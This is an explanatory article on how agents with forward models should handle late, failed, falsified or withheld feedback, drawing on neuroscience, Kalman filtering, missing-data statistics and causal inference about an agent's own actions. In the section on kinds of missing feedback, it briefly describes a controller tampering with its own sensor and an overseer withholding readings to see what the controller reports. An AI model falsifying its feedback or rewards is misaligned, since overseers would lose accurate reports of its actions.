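# How agents with learned forward models should treat missing feedback about their own actions

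## What are efference copies and forward models, and in what ways can feedback go missing?

An efference copy is an internal copy of an outgoing command. When a brain sends a signal to a muscle, or a controller sends one to a motor, a duplicate can go to the part of the system that handles incoming sensation. A forward model combines that copy with what the agent already knows about its situation to predict what will happen next. Both ideas developed in physiology and control engineering, and roboticists later adopted them. An agent with a forward model can form a belief about what it has just done before any sensory feedback arrives. It is harder to determine what the agent should believe when the feedback is late, never arrives, or is false, and the answer depends on how the prediction was made.

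### The fly in the striped cylinder

Every movement an animal makes changes what it senses. The physiologist Erich von Holst called input caused by the animal's own actions reafference and input caused by the world exafference. The receptors cannot separate the two, so the nervous system has to. *Control Systems With A Priori Intentions Register Environmental Disturbances A Posteriori* (Hershberger, 1998) quotes von Holst's example, in which shaking a branch and resting a hand on a branch in the wind produce input from the same receptors in the skin and joints.

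When von Holst and Mittelstaedt published *Das Reafferenzprinzip* in 1950, physiologists mostly studied reflexes, in which a stimulus produces a response. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt started instead with the outgoing command and asked what happens to the sensory input it produces (Hoffmann, 2018, *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*).

Their best-known experiment put a fly inside a cylinder lined with vertical stripes. When the cylinder turns clockwise, the fly turns with it at about the same speed. This reflex helps steady a fly that the wind has knocked off course. When the cylinder stands still and the fly turns counterclockwise of its own accord, the stripes sweep across its eyes in the same way, but the reflex does not pull it back. If it did, the fly could hardly turn.

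Perhaps the brain simply switches the reflex off during voluntary movement. To test this, Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about the long axis of the body and fixed it there upside down, so that the two eyes changed places. A fly in this condition that began to turn inside a stationary cylinder went on circling indefinitely. A disabled reflex could not have driven it round. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt concluded that the reflex stays on and that an efference copy normally cancels its input. Hershberger writes the proposal as a subtraction, where $A$ is the total input and $EC$ the efference copy:

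$$A = A_{re} + A_{ex}, \qquad EC = A_{re}, \qquad A_{ex} = A - EC$$

Stripe motion from left to right counts as positive here. When an upright fly turns counterclockwise at one unit of speed, the visual input is +1 and the copy is +1, so subtracting the copy leaves 0. With the head inverted, the input is −1 but the copy is still +1. The remainder is −2, which pushes the fly further in the direction it was already turning. Without a copy the remainder would have been −1, so a copy that predicts the input for an upright head is worse in this case than no copy.

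The American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry independently reached much the same idea in 1950. He rotated one eye of a swellfish and covered the other, and the fish circled too. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020) report in *A History of Corollary Discharge* that the circling stopped when Sperry removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual centre, that served the rotated eye. Removing other brain regions had no effect. Sperry called the signal corollary discharge. Some authors use that term for any movement-related signal that alters sensory processing, including one that simply blocks sensory input, and reserve "efference copy" for a signal that is used to subtract the expected input. Many use the two terms interchangeably.

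The cells responsible took much longer to find. As late as 2022, the neural basis had "largely remained elusive", according to *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers*. In *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies*, Campbell, Lin and Krapp (2025) now consider the insect evidence strong. They cite recordings from motion-sensitive cells in fruit flies, which show a cancelling signal during spontaneous turns that matches the image motion the turn should produce for each cell. The origin of the signal is still unknown.

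### From a copy to a comparison

A literal copy of a command could not cancel sensory feedback, because the two take different forms. In Hoffmann's example, a command to move the eye addresses at least three pairs of muscles, while the result is a shifting pattern of light on the retina. The forward model has to translate the command into its expected sensory result before that result can be subtracted from the actual feedback.

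In *Internal models in the cerebellum*, Wolpert, Miall and Kawato (1998) define a forward model of the arm as one that predicts the arm's next state from its current state and a motor command. A further stage turns the predicted state into predicted sensations. An inverse model instead supplies the motor command that would bring about a desired change.

Suppose a controller on a water line commands a valve to open and then waits for a reading from a flow meter downstream. Its forward model predicts how much water will flow if the valve opens by a quarter, and its inverse model calculates how far the valve must open to give ten litres a minute.

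In the pipe example, the *state* is the actual condition of the system, including the valve's position, the pressure, and the true flow. The controller never has direct access to it. The *action* is the controller's command, and the *observation* is the meter reading. The controller's *belief state* is a probability distribution over possible states, given all its past actions and observations, such as 97% "open" and 3% "stuck". *Reward* is a score that a learning agent tries to maximize, such as one point for every minute on target. If the plant's engineers compute the reward from the meter reading, a faulty meter corrupts both the observation and the reward.

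The comparator loop then runs like this:

1. The controller sends the command to open the valve.
2. An efference copy of the command goes to the forward model.
3. The forward model combines the copy with the belief state and predicts an observation: ten litres a minute, two seconds from now.
4. The meter's reading arrives: nine.
5. The controller subtracts the prediction from the observation. The prediction error is −1.

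The −1 is easy to calculate, but it can be interpreted and used in different ways. In the scheme Wolpert and colleagues describe, the error is used both to correct the movement and to keep the model accurate. The fly's reflex treats any remainder as motion of the outside world. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, model outside influences explicitly and attribute any remaining error to the model. On the water line, a missing litre could mean a leak, a valve that did not open fully, an outdated model or a bad meter, and the number alone does not make any of these more likely than the others.

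People can also misattribute missing feedback. Hoffmann describes patients with a nerve disease that weakens the feedback from their muscles. When they press a hand against a wall, the wall seems to give way, although the fault is in their sensors. Hoffmann also recounts how the physician Kornmüller paralysed volunteers' eye muscles with curare and told them to look to the right. The whole scene then seemed to jump to the right. Their eyes could still see normally but had not moved, and the prediction was made as if they had.

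### How an agent learns its forward model

An agent can learn a forward model from its own history. It records what it observed, what it did and what it observed next, and adjusts the model until the predictions fit the outcomes. After opening the valve a few thousand times, the controller should predict the results well.

The psychologist Richard Held noticed in 1961 that a fixed efference copy becomes inaccurate, because muscles tire and the same command comes to have a different effect. He suggested that the brain keeps re-estimating the relation between command and effect. Hershberger objects that the brain receives only the total input, in which its own effects and the world's are mixed together. If it could already isolate its own effects, it would not need an efference copy.

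Wilkins and Stathis offer a way round this, which is to include doing nothing among the actions. They define the average effect of an action $a$ as

$$\delta(a) = E[X'(a)] - E[X'(\varnothing)]$$

where $X'$ is the next observation and $\varnothing$ is the null action. For the valve, this is the average reading after "open" minus the average reading after no command. I.e., whatever the pipe would have done anyway drops out. That seems to answer Hershberger, but only on certain assumptions. Outside influences must be the same whichever action the agent takes, and the effect of the action must not change with time. A wearing valve breaks the latter assumption just as a tired muscle does. An agent in that position needs a continuing supply of feedback merely to keep its model current, so a long gap costs it more than the readings it missed.

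A forward model's accuracy also depends on the conditions it was trained in. Wilkins and Stathis discuss a two-legged robot that learned its forward model on flat ground and then successfully used its prediction errors to steady itself on slopes. But the model had learned the pull of gravity as though it were an effect of the robot's own steps, and Wilkins and Stathis point out that the robot would fail to stabilise itself on Mars. Likewise, a valve model trained at one water pressure will still produce definite numbers at half that pressure, but they will be wrong.

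One remedy is to keep several forward models and trust each only where it works. Wolpert and colleagues proposed giving more weight to models with smaller recent prediction errors. Before a movement starts, there is no error to measure, so the weights depend on contextual cues, such as how an object looks before a hand lifts it. When an agent's feedback stops, it again has no error to measure, so it loses its best evidence about which model applies as well as the reading itself.

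### Five kinds of missing feedback

Suppose the controller has commanded the valve to open and its forward model predicts a flow of ten litres a minute. "Missing feedback" can then mean any of the following.

| Case | What has happened | What the controller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Late feedback | The meter works but the signal is slow | Nothing yet, or an old reading |
| Flagged failure | The meter has broken and reports a fault | A fault code |
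| Unflagged failure | The meter has stuck | An ordinary-looking number |
| Falsified reading | Someone has set the number, possibly the controller itself | The number they chose |
| Withheld feedback | An engineer has the reading and keeps it back | Nothing, or a notice that nothing will come |

Forward models handle late feedback better than other kinds of missing feedback. Campbell and colleagues note that top table-tennis players complete a forehand stroke in under 200 milliseconds, while the delay from vision to arm movement is about 160 milliseconds. In their simulations, a controller that relied on feedback alone took an average of 0.79 seconds to settle at a new target when its sensor had no delay, and 1.18 seconds when the delay was 100 milliseconds. A controller with efference copies averaged 0.20 seconds. This advantage is limited to changes that the controller's own commands produce.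 The designs did about equally well against outside disturbances, because a copy of a command can't be used to predict events such as a gust of wind.

Delay can also cause false errors. If the controller compares its current prediction of ten with a reading of zero from before the valve moved, it finds a large error and may open the valve further. Wolpert and colleagues describe a control scheme, the Smith predictor, that avoids this by holding each prediction back until the matching feedback arrives.

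When a failure is flagged, the agent mainly needs to distinguish "no reading" from a reading of zero, usually by representing the missing reading with a separate symbol, ⊥. A zero from a working meter is evidence that the valve is shut, whereas ⊥ is not a quantity and should not enter the subtraction. The fly seems to make this distinction. If darkness counted as zero image motion, Hershberger's equation would leave a remainder of −1 whenever the fly turned counterclockwise, and the turn would reinforce itself. But *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (Vallortigara, 2021) reports that even the head-inverted fly moved fairly normally in the dark. Engineers have filter equations for carrying a belief state across such a gap. These equations need care when the gap is itself evidence about the state, which statisticians call informative missingness. For example, the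 power cut that disables the meter may also hold the valve shut.

A failure is harder to handle when nothing flags it, because a meter stuck at zero and a jammed valve with a working meter produce the same prediction error, −10. The controller will flood the line if it relies on a broken meter, and let the tank run dry if it relies on its model while the valve is jammed.

Campbell and colleagues simulated a milder version in which the sensor's output suddenly fell to 80% of its proper value. Controllers that relied on the sensor reading settled away from their target. The equivalent mistake on the water line would be to deliver 25% too much water so that the meter showed the right figure. The controller with efference copies settled closer to its target, but it had a small lasting error when the machinery had changed and the sensor had not. This trade-off was possible only with sensors that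 respond mainly to change, as many biological ones do. An ordinary flow meter measures the flow itself, so a controller that used one would not benefit.

A falsified reading can be worse still, because whoever falsifies it can choose its value. If the meter shows the predicted ten while the valve is shut, the comparator finds no prediction error. If the controller falsified the reading, it engaged in sensor tampering, which means changing what a sensor reports without making the corresponding change in the world. The controller also has an efference copy of the tampering command, so a forward model that covers that command should predict a reading of ten and no water.

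Withheld feedback may look to the controller just like a delay or a broken meter, but somebody knows the answer and has decided not to pass it on. The engineer acts as an overseer, someone who judges the controller's behaviour and may reward or correct it. The engineer might withhold a reading to find out what the controller reports when it cannot check, or might withhold a verdict on the controller's conduct.

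The forward model predicts ten litres a minute in all five cases because its output depends only on the command and the controller's prior estimate. In which of these cases can the agent rely on that prediction?

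## What should an agent believe when an expected observation does not arrive?

When an expected reading does not arrive, an agent should keep its forward model's prediction if the model is sound and the reading is missing for a reason unrelated to what it would have shown. In most systems, the agent should also become less certain of that prediction with each step that passes without a reading. If the chance of a reading going missing depends on the outcome, the agent should treat the missing reading as an observation, which can overturn a confident prediction.

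### Prediction without correction

Engineers often combine a forward model with a sensor by means of a Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. The filter stores its belief state as an estimate $m$ and a variance $P$, which is the average squared error it expects that estimate to have. For a single quantity $x$, such as the flow in a pipe, it assumes that

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t$$

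Here $u$ is the command, $b$ is the command's effect, and $y$ is the sensor reading. The number $a$ is the factor by which an error in the current estimate grows or shrinks by the next step. Random disturbances $w$ have variance $q$, and sensor noise $v$ has variance $r$. At each time step the filter predicts,

$$m^- = a\,m + b\,u, \qquad P^- = a^2P + q$$

and then corrects:

$$K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + r}, \qquad m' = m^- + K(y - m^-), \qquad P' = (1-K)P^-$$

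The gain $K$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of the prediction error added to the prediction to get the new estimate. Suppose the controller on the water line predicts ten litres a minute with a variance of 4, and its meter has a noise variance of 1. The gain is then 0.8, so a reading of nine moves the estimate to 9.2 and cuts the variance to 0.8.

The command appears only in the predict step, so an agent that has lost its feedback can still carry out that step.

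To work out what the filter should do in a gap, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, imagined a dummy reading arriving whenever the real one did not. They gave the dummy a noise variance of $\sigma^2$ and let $\sigma^2$ grow without limit. A reading with infinite noise gets a gain of zero, so the correction vanishes and only the prediction remains:

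$$m' = m^-, \qquad P' = a^2P + q$$

A controller that recorded the missing reading as zero would, with the gain of 0.8, lower its estimate from ten litres a minute to two. Its variance would also fall to 0.8, even though no measurement had arrived.

Sinopoli and colleagues show that the filter that skips its correction when a reading is missing has the smallest possible error variance, given the readings that arrived and the record of when they arrived. Running it requires knowing whether the current reading arrived, but not how often readings go missing. Simpler filters with one fixed gain did worse in the comparison, and they do worse still if readings arrive at a different rate from the one the designer assumed.

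How quickly the uncertainty grows depends mostly on $a$. The figures below start from a variance of 1 and take $q = 1$.

| System | $a$ | Variance after 1 missed reading | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flow that settles back to the level the valve sets | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| A running total, such as water delivered so far | 1 | 2 | 11 | Grows steadily |
| A pole tipping over | 1.2 | 2.4 | 123 | Grows exponentially |

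An agent can leave the first system unobserved indefinitely and still know its approximate state. If the variance of its prediction had started above 5.3, the agent would even have become more certain during the gap, because the effects of old disturbances fade in a system that settles down. For the tipping pole, however, the prediction is almost useless after ten missed readings.

### How many readings can an agent afford to lose?

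Suppose that each reading of an unstable system arrives with probability $\lambda$, independently of the others. Sinopoli and colleagues proved that there is a critical arrival rate. Above it, the expected variance stays bounded, and at or below it the expected variance can grow without limit. For one unstable variable the critical rate is

$$\lambda_c = 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}$$

which comes to about 0.31 for $a = 1.2$ and 0.36 for $a = 1.25$.

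The formula holds because each lost reading multiplies the variance by at least $a^2$, while a reading that arrives brings it back below $r$, however large it had become. A run of $k$ losses has probability $(1-\lambda)^k$ and multiplies the variance by about $a^{2k}$, so it contributes roughly $[(1-\lambda)a^2]^k$ to the average. These contributions have a finite sum only if $(1-\lambda)a^2 < 1$.

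With $a = 1.2$ and an arrival rate of 20%, a run of twenty losses has a probability of about 1.2% and multiplies the variance by about 1,470, so it contributes about 17, and longer runs contribute more. At an arrival rate of 40%, the same run contributes about 0.05. With several unstable variables, the formula gives only a lower bound on the critical rate, and Sinopoli and colleagues compute an upper bound numerically.

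An agent whose average variance is unbounded might still have a usable estimate most of the time and occasionally have almost none. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in a later paper also titled *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, show that the variance settles into a stable distribution at any arrival rate above zero. Below the critical rate, that distribution may have no finite mean, because the variance grows so large during the rare long gaps. Whether that's acceptable depends on what happens during those gaps, and a single one is long enough for the tipping pole to fall.

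In control, Sinopoli and colleagues count a long delay as a loss, since data that arrives too late can't guide the action. They also suggest that an agent might wait a little longer if it expects the late reading to reduce its uncertainty a lot.

### Ignorable and informative missingness

All of this assumes that whether a reading arrives does not depend on the state. Sinopoli and colleagues mention a case in which that assumption would fail, a pursuit game in which sensors scattered over the terrain track the evaders. Sightings near the boundary of the network would arrive at a different rate from sightings in the middle. If they arrive less often near the boundary, a missing sighting is evidence that the evader is there. A tracker that only widened the uncertainty around its old prediction would ignore that evidence.

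Statisticians had met the same problem in incomplete data sets. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave two conditions under which a Bayesian analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. One is that the data are "missing at random", meaning that, given everything the analyst observed, the chance of the gaps is the same whatever the missing values are. The other is that the parameters of the missing-data process are "distinct" from the parameters the analyst wants to learn. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, define distinctness here as independence in the prior. When both conditions hold, the missingness is ignorable. Missingness is informative when the chance of a gap depends on the unseen outcome.

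The name "missing at random" is slightly misleading, because the gaps can follow a strong pattern as long as it depends only on things the analyst has observed. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* uses a weighing scale to illustrate data missing completely at random (MCAR), at random (MAR) and not at random (MNAR). A scale with a flat battery loses readings regardless of what is on it (MCAR). A scale may lose more readings on a soft surface than a hard one (MAR), which does no harm if the analyst knows the surface and the losses are random within each type. But if the scale fails more often with heavy objects (MNAR), the remaining readings make the objects look lighter than they are.

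An agent's observations include its own commands. Suppose the pump's motor interferes with the flow meter, so that readings tend to vanish when the controller starts the pump. The controller has an efference copy of the start command, so it can attribute these gaps to the motor. The gaps are ignorable as long as the interference is equally likely at every flow rate.

The condition about distinct parameters is easier to overlook. In a plant where poor maintenance wears out both valves and meters, each meter dropout might be unrelated to the flow at that moment, but after many dropouts the controller should consider it more likely that its valves are worn.

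Seaman and colleagues also point out that, on Rubin's account, ignorability is a property of the *assumed* model of missingness, whether or not that model is correct. An agent can therefore satisfy the condition just by assuming that its sensor fails at random, and it lacks the readings that would expose the mistake. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends finding more data about the causes of the gaps, or checking how much the conclusions change under different assumptions. On the water line, engineers could get such data by testing the meter in a deliberately flooded pipe.

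### A silent meter and a burst pipe

Bayes' rule covers both kinds of missingness once ⊥, the symbol for "no reading", counts as one of the possible observations. Writing $h$ for the history before the latest command $u$,

$$P(x \mid \bot, u, h) = \frac{P(\bot \mid x, u)\,P(x \mid u, h)}{\sum_{x'} P(\bot \mid x', u)\,P(x' \mid u, h)}$$

The forward model supplies $P(x \mid u, h)$. The other factor, $P(\bot \mid x, u)$, comes from a model of the sensor and gives the probability that a reading goes missing in each possible state. If that probability is the same for every $x$, it cancels, and the agent's belief after a missing reading is the forward model's prediction.

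Suppose the controller has commanded the valve to open, and allow only two possibilities: the valve opened normally, or the pipe burst. The forward model gives the normal outcome a probability of 95%. Readings go missing 2% of the time when the valve has opened normally, and 40% of the time when the pipe has burst, since the escaping water tends to get into the meter's wiring. Then

$$P(\text{opened} \mid \bot) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.019}{0.039} \approx 0.49$$

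One missing reading has lowered the controller's confidence from 95% to about 50%. If the dropout rate had been 2% in both cases, its confidence would have stayed at 95%.

The arrival of a reading is therefore evidence too. It raises the probability of a normal opening from 95% to about 97% before the controller looks at the value. An agent that becomes more confident when a reading arrives should become correspondingly less confident when one is missing.

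The result depends heavily on the dropout rate after a burst, which the controller probably has the least data on because pipes seldom burst.

| Dropout rate if the pipe has burst | Belief that the valve opened normally |
|---|---|
| 2% | 95% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 40% | 49% |
| 80% | 32% |

The controller also needs to know whether successive dropouts are independent. If they are, a second missing reading lowers the belief from 49% to about 5%. If a meter that drops out stays out until it is repaired, the second missing reading was certain either way, so the belief stays at 49%. Anyone who can choose when the meter drops out can also change the dropout rates.

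A single best estimate isn't much use here. If no water reaches the meter after a burst, the expected flow is 4.9 litres a minute, which neither possibility predicts. A controller that acted on this estimate might open the valve further, which would be wasteful in one case and harmful in the other. It should keep the two possibilities separate and look for evidence to distinguish them, such as a reading from a pressure gauge upstream.

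### Sensors that transmit only when surprised

Silence can also reduce uncertainty. Some sensors are designed to save battery power and bandwidth by transmitting only when they have something new to report. Under the "send-on-delta" rule, which *Distributed Event-based State Estimation* (2015) describes, a sensor transmits when its reading has moved by more than a set amount since the last transmission. If the sensor last sent 10 and the set amount is 0.5, silence means that the current reading is between 9.5 and 10.5. A Bayesian estimator can condition on that range just as it would on an exact reading.

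Han, Mo and colleagues (2014), in *Stochastic Event-triggered Sensor Schedule for Remote State Estimation*, made the rule probabilistic, which keeps the mathematics exact. In one version, the estimator sends its prediction to the sensor, and the sensor calculates the prediction error $z$. It then stays silent with probability

$$P(\bot \mid z) = e^{-Zz^2/2}$$

where the designer chooses $Z$. Large errors almost always trigger a transmission, so silence suggests that the prediction was about right. The filter should therefore leave its estimate alone and *reduce* its variance. It carries out the usual correct step as if a reading had matched the prediction, but with a noise variance of $r + 1/Z$ in place of $r$.

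With a predicted variance of 4, sensor noise of 1 and $1/Z = 5$, a reading would reduce the variance to 0.8, this informative silence reduces it to 2.4, and an uninformative silence would leave it at 4. Han and colleagues also show that this scheme has no critical arrival rate, because the sensor becomes more likely to transmit as the estimator's error grows, and long gaps therefore no longer coincide with large errors.

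In the other version, the sensor gets no prediction and tends to stay silent when its reading is close to zero, so silence pulls the estimate towards zero. Treating ⊥ as a very noisy zero is correct for this sensor but would be a bad mistake with an ordinary broken meter.

A lost message looks the same as a sensor that sent nothing. Xu, Mo and Xie (2018), in *Remote State Estimation with Stochastic Event-triggered Sensor Schedule*, worked out what to believe when the estimator knows only how often the channel loses messages. The estimator should use a weighted mixture of two beliefs. The first applies if the channel was working, which means the sensor sent nothing. The second applies if the channel was down, so the silence is no evidence about the reading and the prediction stands. Suppose the channel in the example is down 10% of the time. It is then down in about 14% of silent steps, although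 in most of these the sensor had nothing to send. The variance after a silence is about 2.6 instead of 2.4.

Tracking every explanation soon takes a lot of computation, because each step doubles the number of possible loss histories. After ten steps there are 1,024, so Xu and colleagues also give approximations. They note that when the decision to transmit doesn't depend on the measured value, the estimate can be computed without determining which explanation is true. This is again Rubin's ignorable case.

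Treating missing observations as evidence can improve estimates only modestly. In a simulation in *Learning Hidden Markov Models for Linear Gaussian Systems* (2020), two estimators that did this had average errors of 0.291 and 0.296, compared with 0.302 for a Kalman filter that did not. The effect is far larger in the burst pipe example because its two dropout rates differ by a factor of twenty.

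### When the forward model is wrong

The Kalman filter calculates its variance $P$ from $a$, $q$, $r$ and the record of which readings arrived, not from the values of those readings. A filter with a faulty forward model therefore calculates the same variance as one with a perfect model. Only prediction errors can reveal the fault, and there are none during a gap because no readings arrive to compare with the predictions.

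Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, in *Forward dynamic models in human motor control*, simulated a filter of this kind to explain how people misjudge the position of a hand they have moved in the dark. The filter's model of the arm was accurate except that it overestimated the effect of force. The filter therefore overestimated how far the simulated hand had moved, and the error grew until sensory correction balanced it. A force that assisted the movement increased this bias but left the variance unchanged. The correction depended on the simulated arm's sense of position, without which nothing would have limited the error.

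Suppose the controller on the water line tracks the water delivered to a tank. In its model, the valve passes 10 litres a minute, but the valve has worn and now passes 9.5. The controller knows the starting volume exactly and allows for random disturbances with a variance of 0.25 each minute, but then the level gauge fails.

| Minutes without a reading | Actual overestimate from the worn valve | Filter's stated standard deviation |
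|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 litres | 0.5 litres |
| 16 | 8 litres | 2 litres |
| 100 | 50 litres | 5 litres |

After a hundred minutes, the estimate is off by ten times the filter's reported standard deviation. The filter has correctly widened its uncertainty, but that uncertainty grows only with the square root of time because it assumes random errors that partly cancel, while a consistent error grows in proportion to time. With a working gauge and a gain of one half, the same faulty model would have steadily overestimated by only half a litre.

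Raising $q$ helps for a while, but the consistent error eventually exceeds any fixed allowance for random errors. A better remedy is to treat the valve's flow rate as an unknown constant. If its standard deviation is 0.5 litres a minute, the controller's stated uncertainty after a hundred minutes is about 50 litres, which is the right size. This works only for the parts of the model that the designer thought to treat as uncertain.

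A wrong model of when a sensor stays silent does similar damage. Schmitt and Noack (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Innovation-based Stochastic and Deterministic Event Triggers*, examined a filter built for Han and colleagues' probabilistic rule when the sensor follows a different rule, such as a fixed threshold. The filter's stated variance can then fall below the true variance of its error. The errors introduced by silence are correlated from one step to the next, so the problem gets worse in long gaps. In their simulated tracking problem, the filter's variance remained reliable until the sensor was transmitting on only about one step in ten. An agent that treats silence as evidence that its predictions are right is most exposed to this mistake, because each silent step makes it more confident.

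### Why an agent must not learn from its own filled-in values

*Tutorial Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Robotic Manipulation for Space Debris Salvage* says that the Kalman filter tends to be over-confident in its model. Its remedy is to update the model using the discrepancy between predicted and actual sensory output. When readings are missing, a designer may fill the gaps with the model's predictions, a form of imputation, but the update requires actual output.

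It is fine to act on a filled-in value, because the controller needs some estimate of the flow to decide what to do next. It is also fine to use predictions to compare possible actions, which Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan list among the uses of a forward model under the name of mental practice. Filling in a value causes harm when the record loses its ⊥ and the prediction re-enters the filter, or the model's training data, as an observation.

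When $a$, $q$ and $r$ all equal 1 and readings arrive at every step, the filter's variance after each correction settles at about 0.62. If the readings stop and the filter receives its own predictions instead, every prediction error is zero, so the estimate is the same as if it had received ⊥. But the filter still reduces its variance at each step as if it had received a real reading, so its reported variance stays at 0.62, while the true variance reaches 10.62 after ten steps. When the readings resume, the filter applies a gain of 0.62 to the first one instead of 0.92, and so corrects its estimate too little.

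Training goes wrong for the same reason. Seaman and colleagues write the likelihood of incomplete data as an integral over every value the missing entries could have taken. For a single missing reading with ignorable missingness and model parameters $\theta$, this gives

$$\int f_\theta(y)\,dy = 1$$

The missing reading contributes a factor of 1 to the likelihood whatever $\theta$ is, so it should not change the model. An imputed reading $\hat{y}$ contributes $f_\theta(\hat{y})$ instead, which the learner can increase by concentrating more probability on its own prediction, so training rewards overconfidence.

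For example, if 100 real flow readings have a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, the standard error of the mean is 0.2. Adding 300 imputed readings of exactly 10 leaves the mean unchanged but lowers the apparent variance to 1 and the apparent standard error to 0.05. If the valve then wears until the true flow is 8, and nine readings in ten are still imputed from a saved copy of the old model, the learned average will be 9.8. The same would happen if a learning agent filled in a missing reward with its own estimate of how well it had done.

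Informative missingness also distorts what the controller learns. At the rates used above, 10,000 valve openings would include 500 bursts. The meter would report on 300 of those bursts and on 9,310 of the normal openings, leaving 390 silent cases. A controller that fills these in with the forward model's prediction, "opened", will learn a burst rate of 3% instead of 5%. Discarding the silent cases only raises the estimate to 3.1%. At its next missing reading, a controller that has learned the 3% rate will be 62% confident that the valve opened normally, when it should be 49% confident.

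Expectation-maximization is a sound way to use the model's predictions here. The controller divides each silent case between the two explanations in proportion to their current probabilities, re-estimates the burst rate from the totals, and repeats. Starting from 3%, its estimates rise to 4.5%, 4.9%, and then 5.0%. It records each silent case only as silence, not as an observed open valve or burst pipe. The method also needs the two dropout rates, 2% and 40%, which the controller can't get from the silent cases and must get from cases where someone checked the pipe.

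## What may an agent infer from its own action alone?

An agent without feedback may use its own action to predict that action's effects, but it should not treat the action as evidence of the hidden conditions that would have justified it. Someone who watches an engineer open a valve can infer that the engineer had a reason, such as high pressure. If a controller opens the valve on a guess, its action is no evidence that the pressure was high. An agent can easily confuse the two cases if it learned its forward model from records of people's actions, and without the next reading, it has no feedback to correct the mistake.

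### Seeing a valve opened and opening it

Suppose the controller on the water line has no pressure gauge, but it has logs from expert operators who did. The pressure is low 20% of the time, and the experts opened the valve only then. A given opening lets through ten litres a minute at low pressure and twenty at normal pressure, so the logs show a flow of ten after every opening. When a model trained on these logs sees an expert open the valve, Bayes' rule gives

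$$P(\text{low} \mid \text{open}) = \frac{1 \times 0.2}{1 \times 0.2 + 0 \times 0.8} = 1$$

This is correct, because the expert had looked at the gauge. But the controller may also use the model to choose its own commands, by sampling from the model's predictions of what an expert would do. The model has no pressure reading, so it gives "open" a probability of 20%, and sooner or later the controller opens the valve. If the controller then updates on its own command as it would on an expert's, it becomes certain that the pressure is low and that ten litres a minute are flowing. There is still an 80% chance that the pressure is normal and the flow is twenty litres a minute.

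Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this mistake an auto-suggestive delusion. They avoid it by treating the agent's own action as an intervention, written $do(a)$, which means that the agent set the action itself without knowing the hidden condition. The command is then equally likely at either pressure, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule, just as a dropout rate does when it is the same in every state:

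$$P(\text{low} \mid do(\text{open})) = P(\text{low}) = 0.2$$

To predict the outcome $o$, the agent averages over the hidden condition $\theta$, using the probabilities it held before acting:

$$P(o \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)$$

For the valve, this gives a 20% chance of ten litres a minute and an 80% chance of twenty.

After intervening, an agent can still infer the effects of its action. If opening the valve lowers the pressure in the pipe, the controller should expect lower pressure afterwards. Ortega and colleagues point out that the agent therefore has to know whether the action causes the hidden condition or the other way round, and a correlation in the logs doesn't show which.

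The command is uninformative here only because the controller had no gauge. If the controller had read a gauge, opened the valve and then lost the reading in a restart, its command would be good evidence that the pressure had been low.

### Why missing feedback makes the delusion worse

The delusion can occur even if the experts are imperfect. Suppose they open the valve 90% of the time when the pressure is low and 5% of the time when it is normal. Suppose also that a working flow meter has a 95% chance of reading about twenty at normal pressure and a 5% chance at low pressure. The controller's belief that the pressure is low then depends on how it treats its own commands.

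| What has happened | Belief if commands count as evidence | Belief if commands count as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| One "open" command, no reading | 82% | 20% |
| Two "open" commands, no reading | 99% | 20% |
| One "open" command, and the meter shows twenty | 19% | 1% |

A single reading undoes most of the error. Without readings, the deluded controller grows more confident with every command it sends.

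The delusion also affects what the controller does next. Before acting, it predicts a 22% chance that an expert would open the valve. After it sends one command to open the valve and gets no reading, that prediction rises to about 75%. Since the controller copies its predictions, it will probably send the command again.

Ortega and colleagues found the same tendency in a simulation with five slot machines. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A model that imitated this expert and counted its own choices as evidence settled mainly on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines early on and was mostly choosing the best one by the end of all three runs. Three runs of each kind only illustrate the effect, but the calculation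 for the valve shows why it should occur.

The paper compares the remedy to an efference copy that must record both the command and the fact that the agent issued it. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating $x$ and $do(x)$ as different symbols, so "an expert opened the valve" and "I opened the valve" would be separate entries in the controller's history.

### Retraining on the agent's own actions

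More expert logs would not fix the controller, because its model already predicts the experts as well as is possible without a pressure gauge. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) makes the general argument that this fault comes from the structure of the data, so a larger model trained on more of the same data will still have it.

Ortega and colleagues proposed a training method in which the agent acts and an expert then reveals what they would have done instead. The expert has to know the hidden condition and be available throughout training. Douglas and colleagues showed that an agent doesn't need the expert if it retrains on its own actions and their outcomes.

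Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has fifteen switches. The correct settings of ten switches were the same in every game, while those of the other five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data always knew the full code, so whenever they flipped one of these five switches, it ended up in the right position. A small model trained on their games learned to expect success after its own guesses too. The researchers measured the delusion as the divergence between the model's predicted chance that the padlock was solved and the true chance.

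| Model | Delusion | Padlocks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Then retrained on its own games | 0.18 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | Not reported | 0.05% |

Retraining removed most of the delusion by teaching the model not to treat its own guesses as evidence about the code. Its success rate hardly improved, because the code was still hidden.

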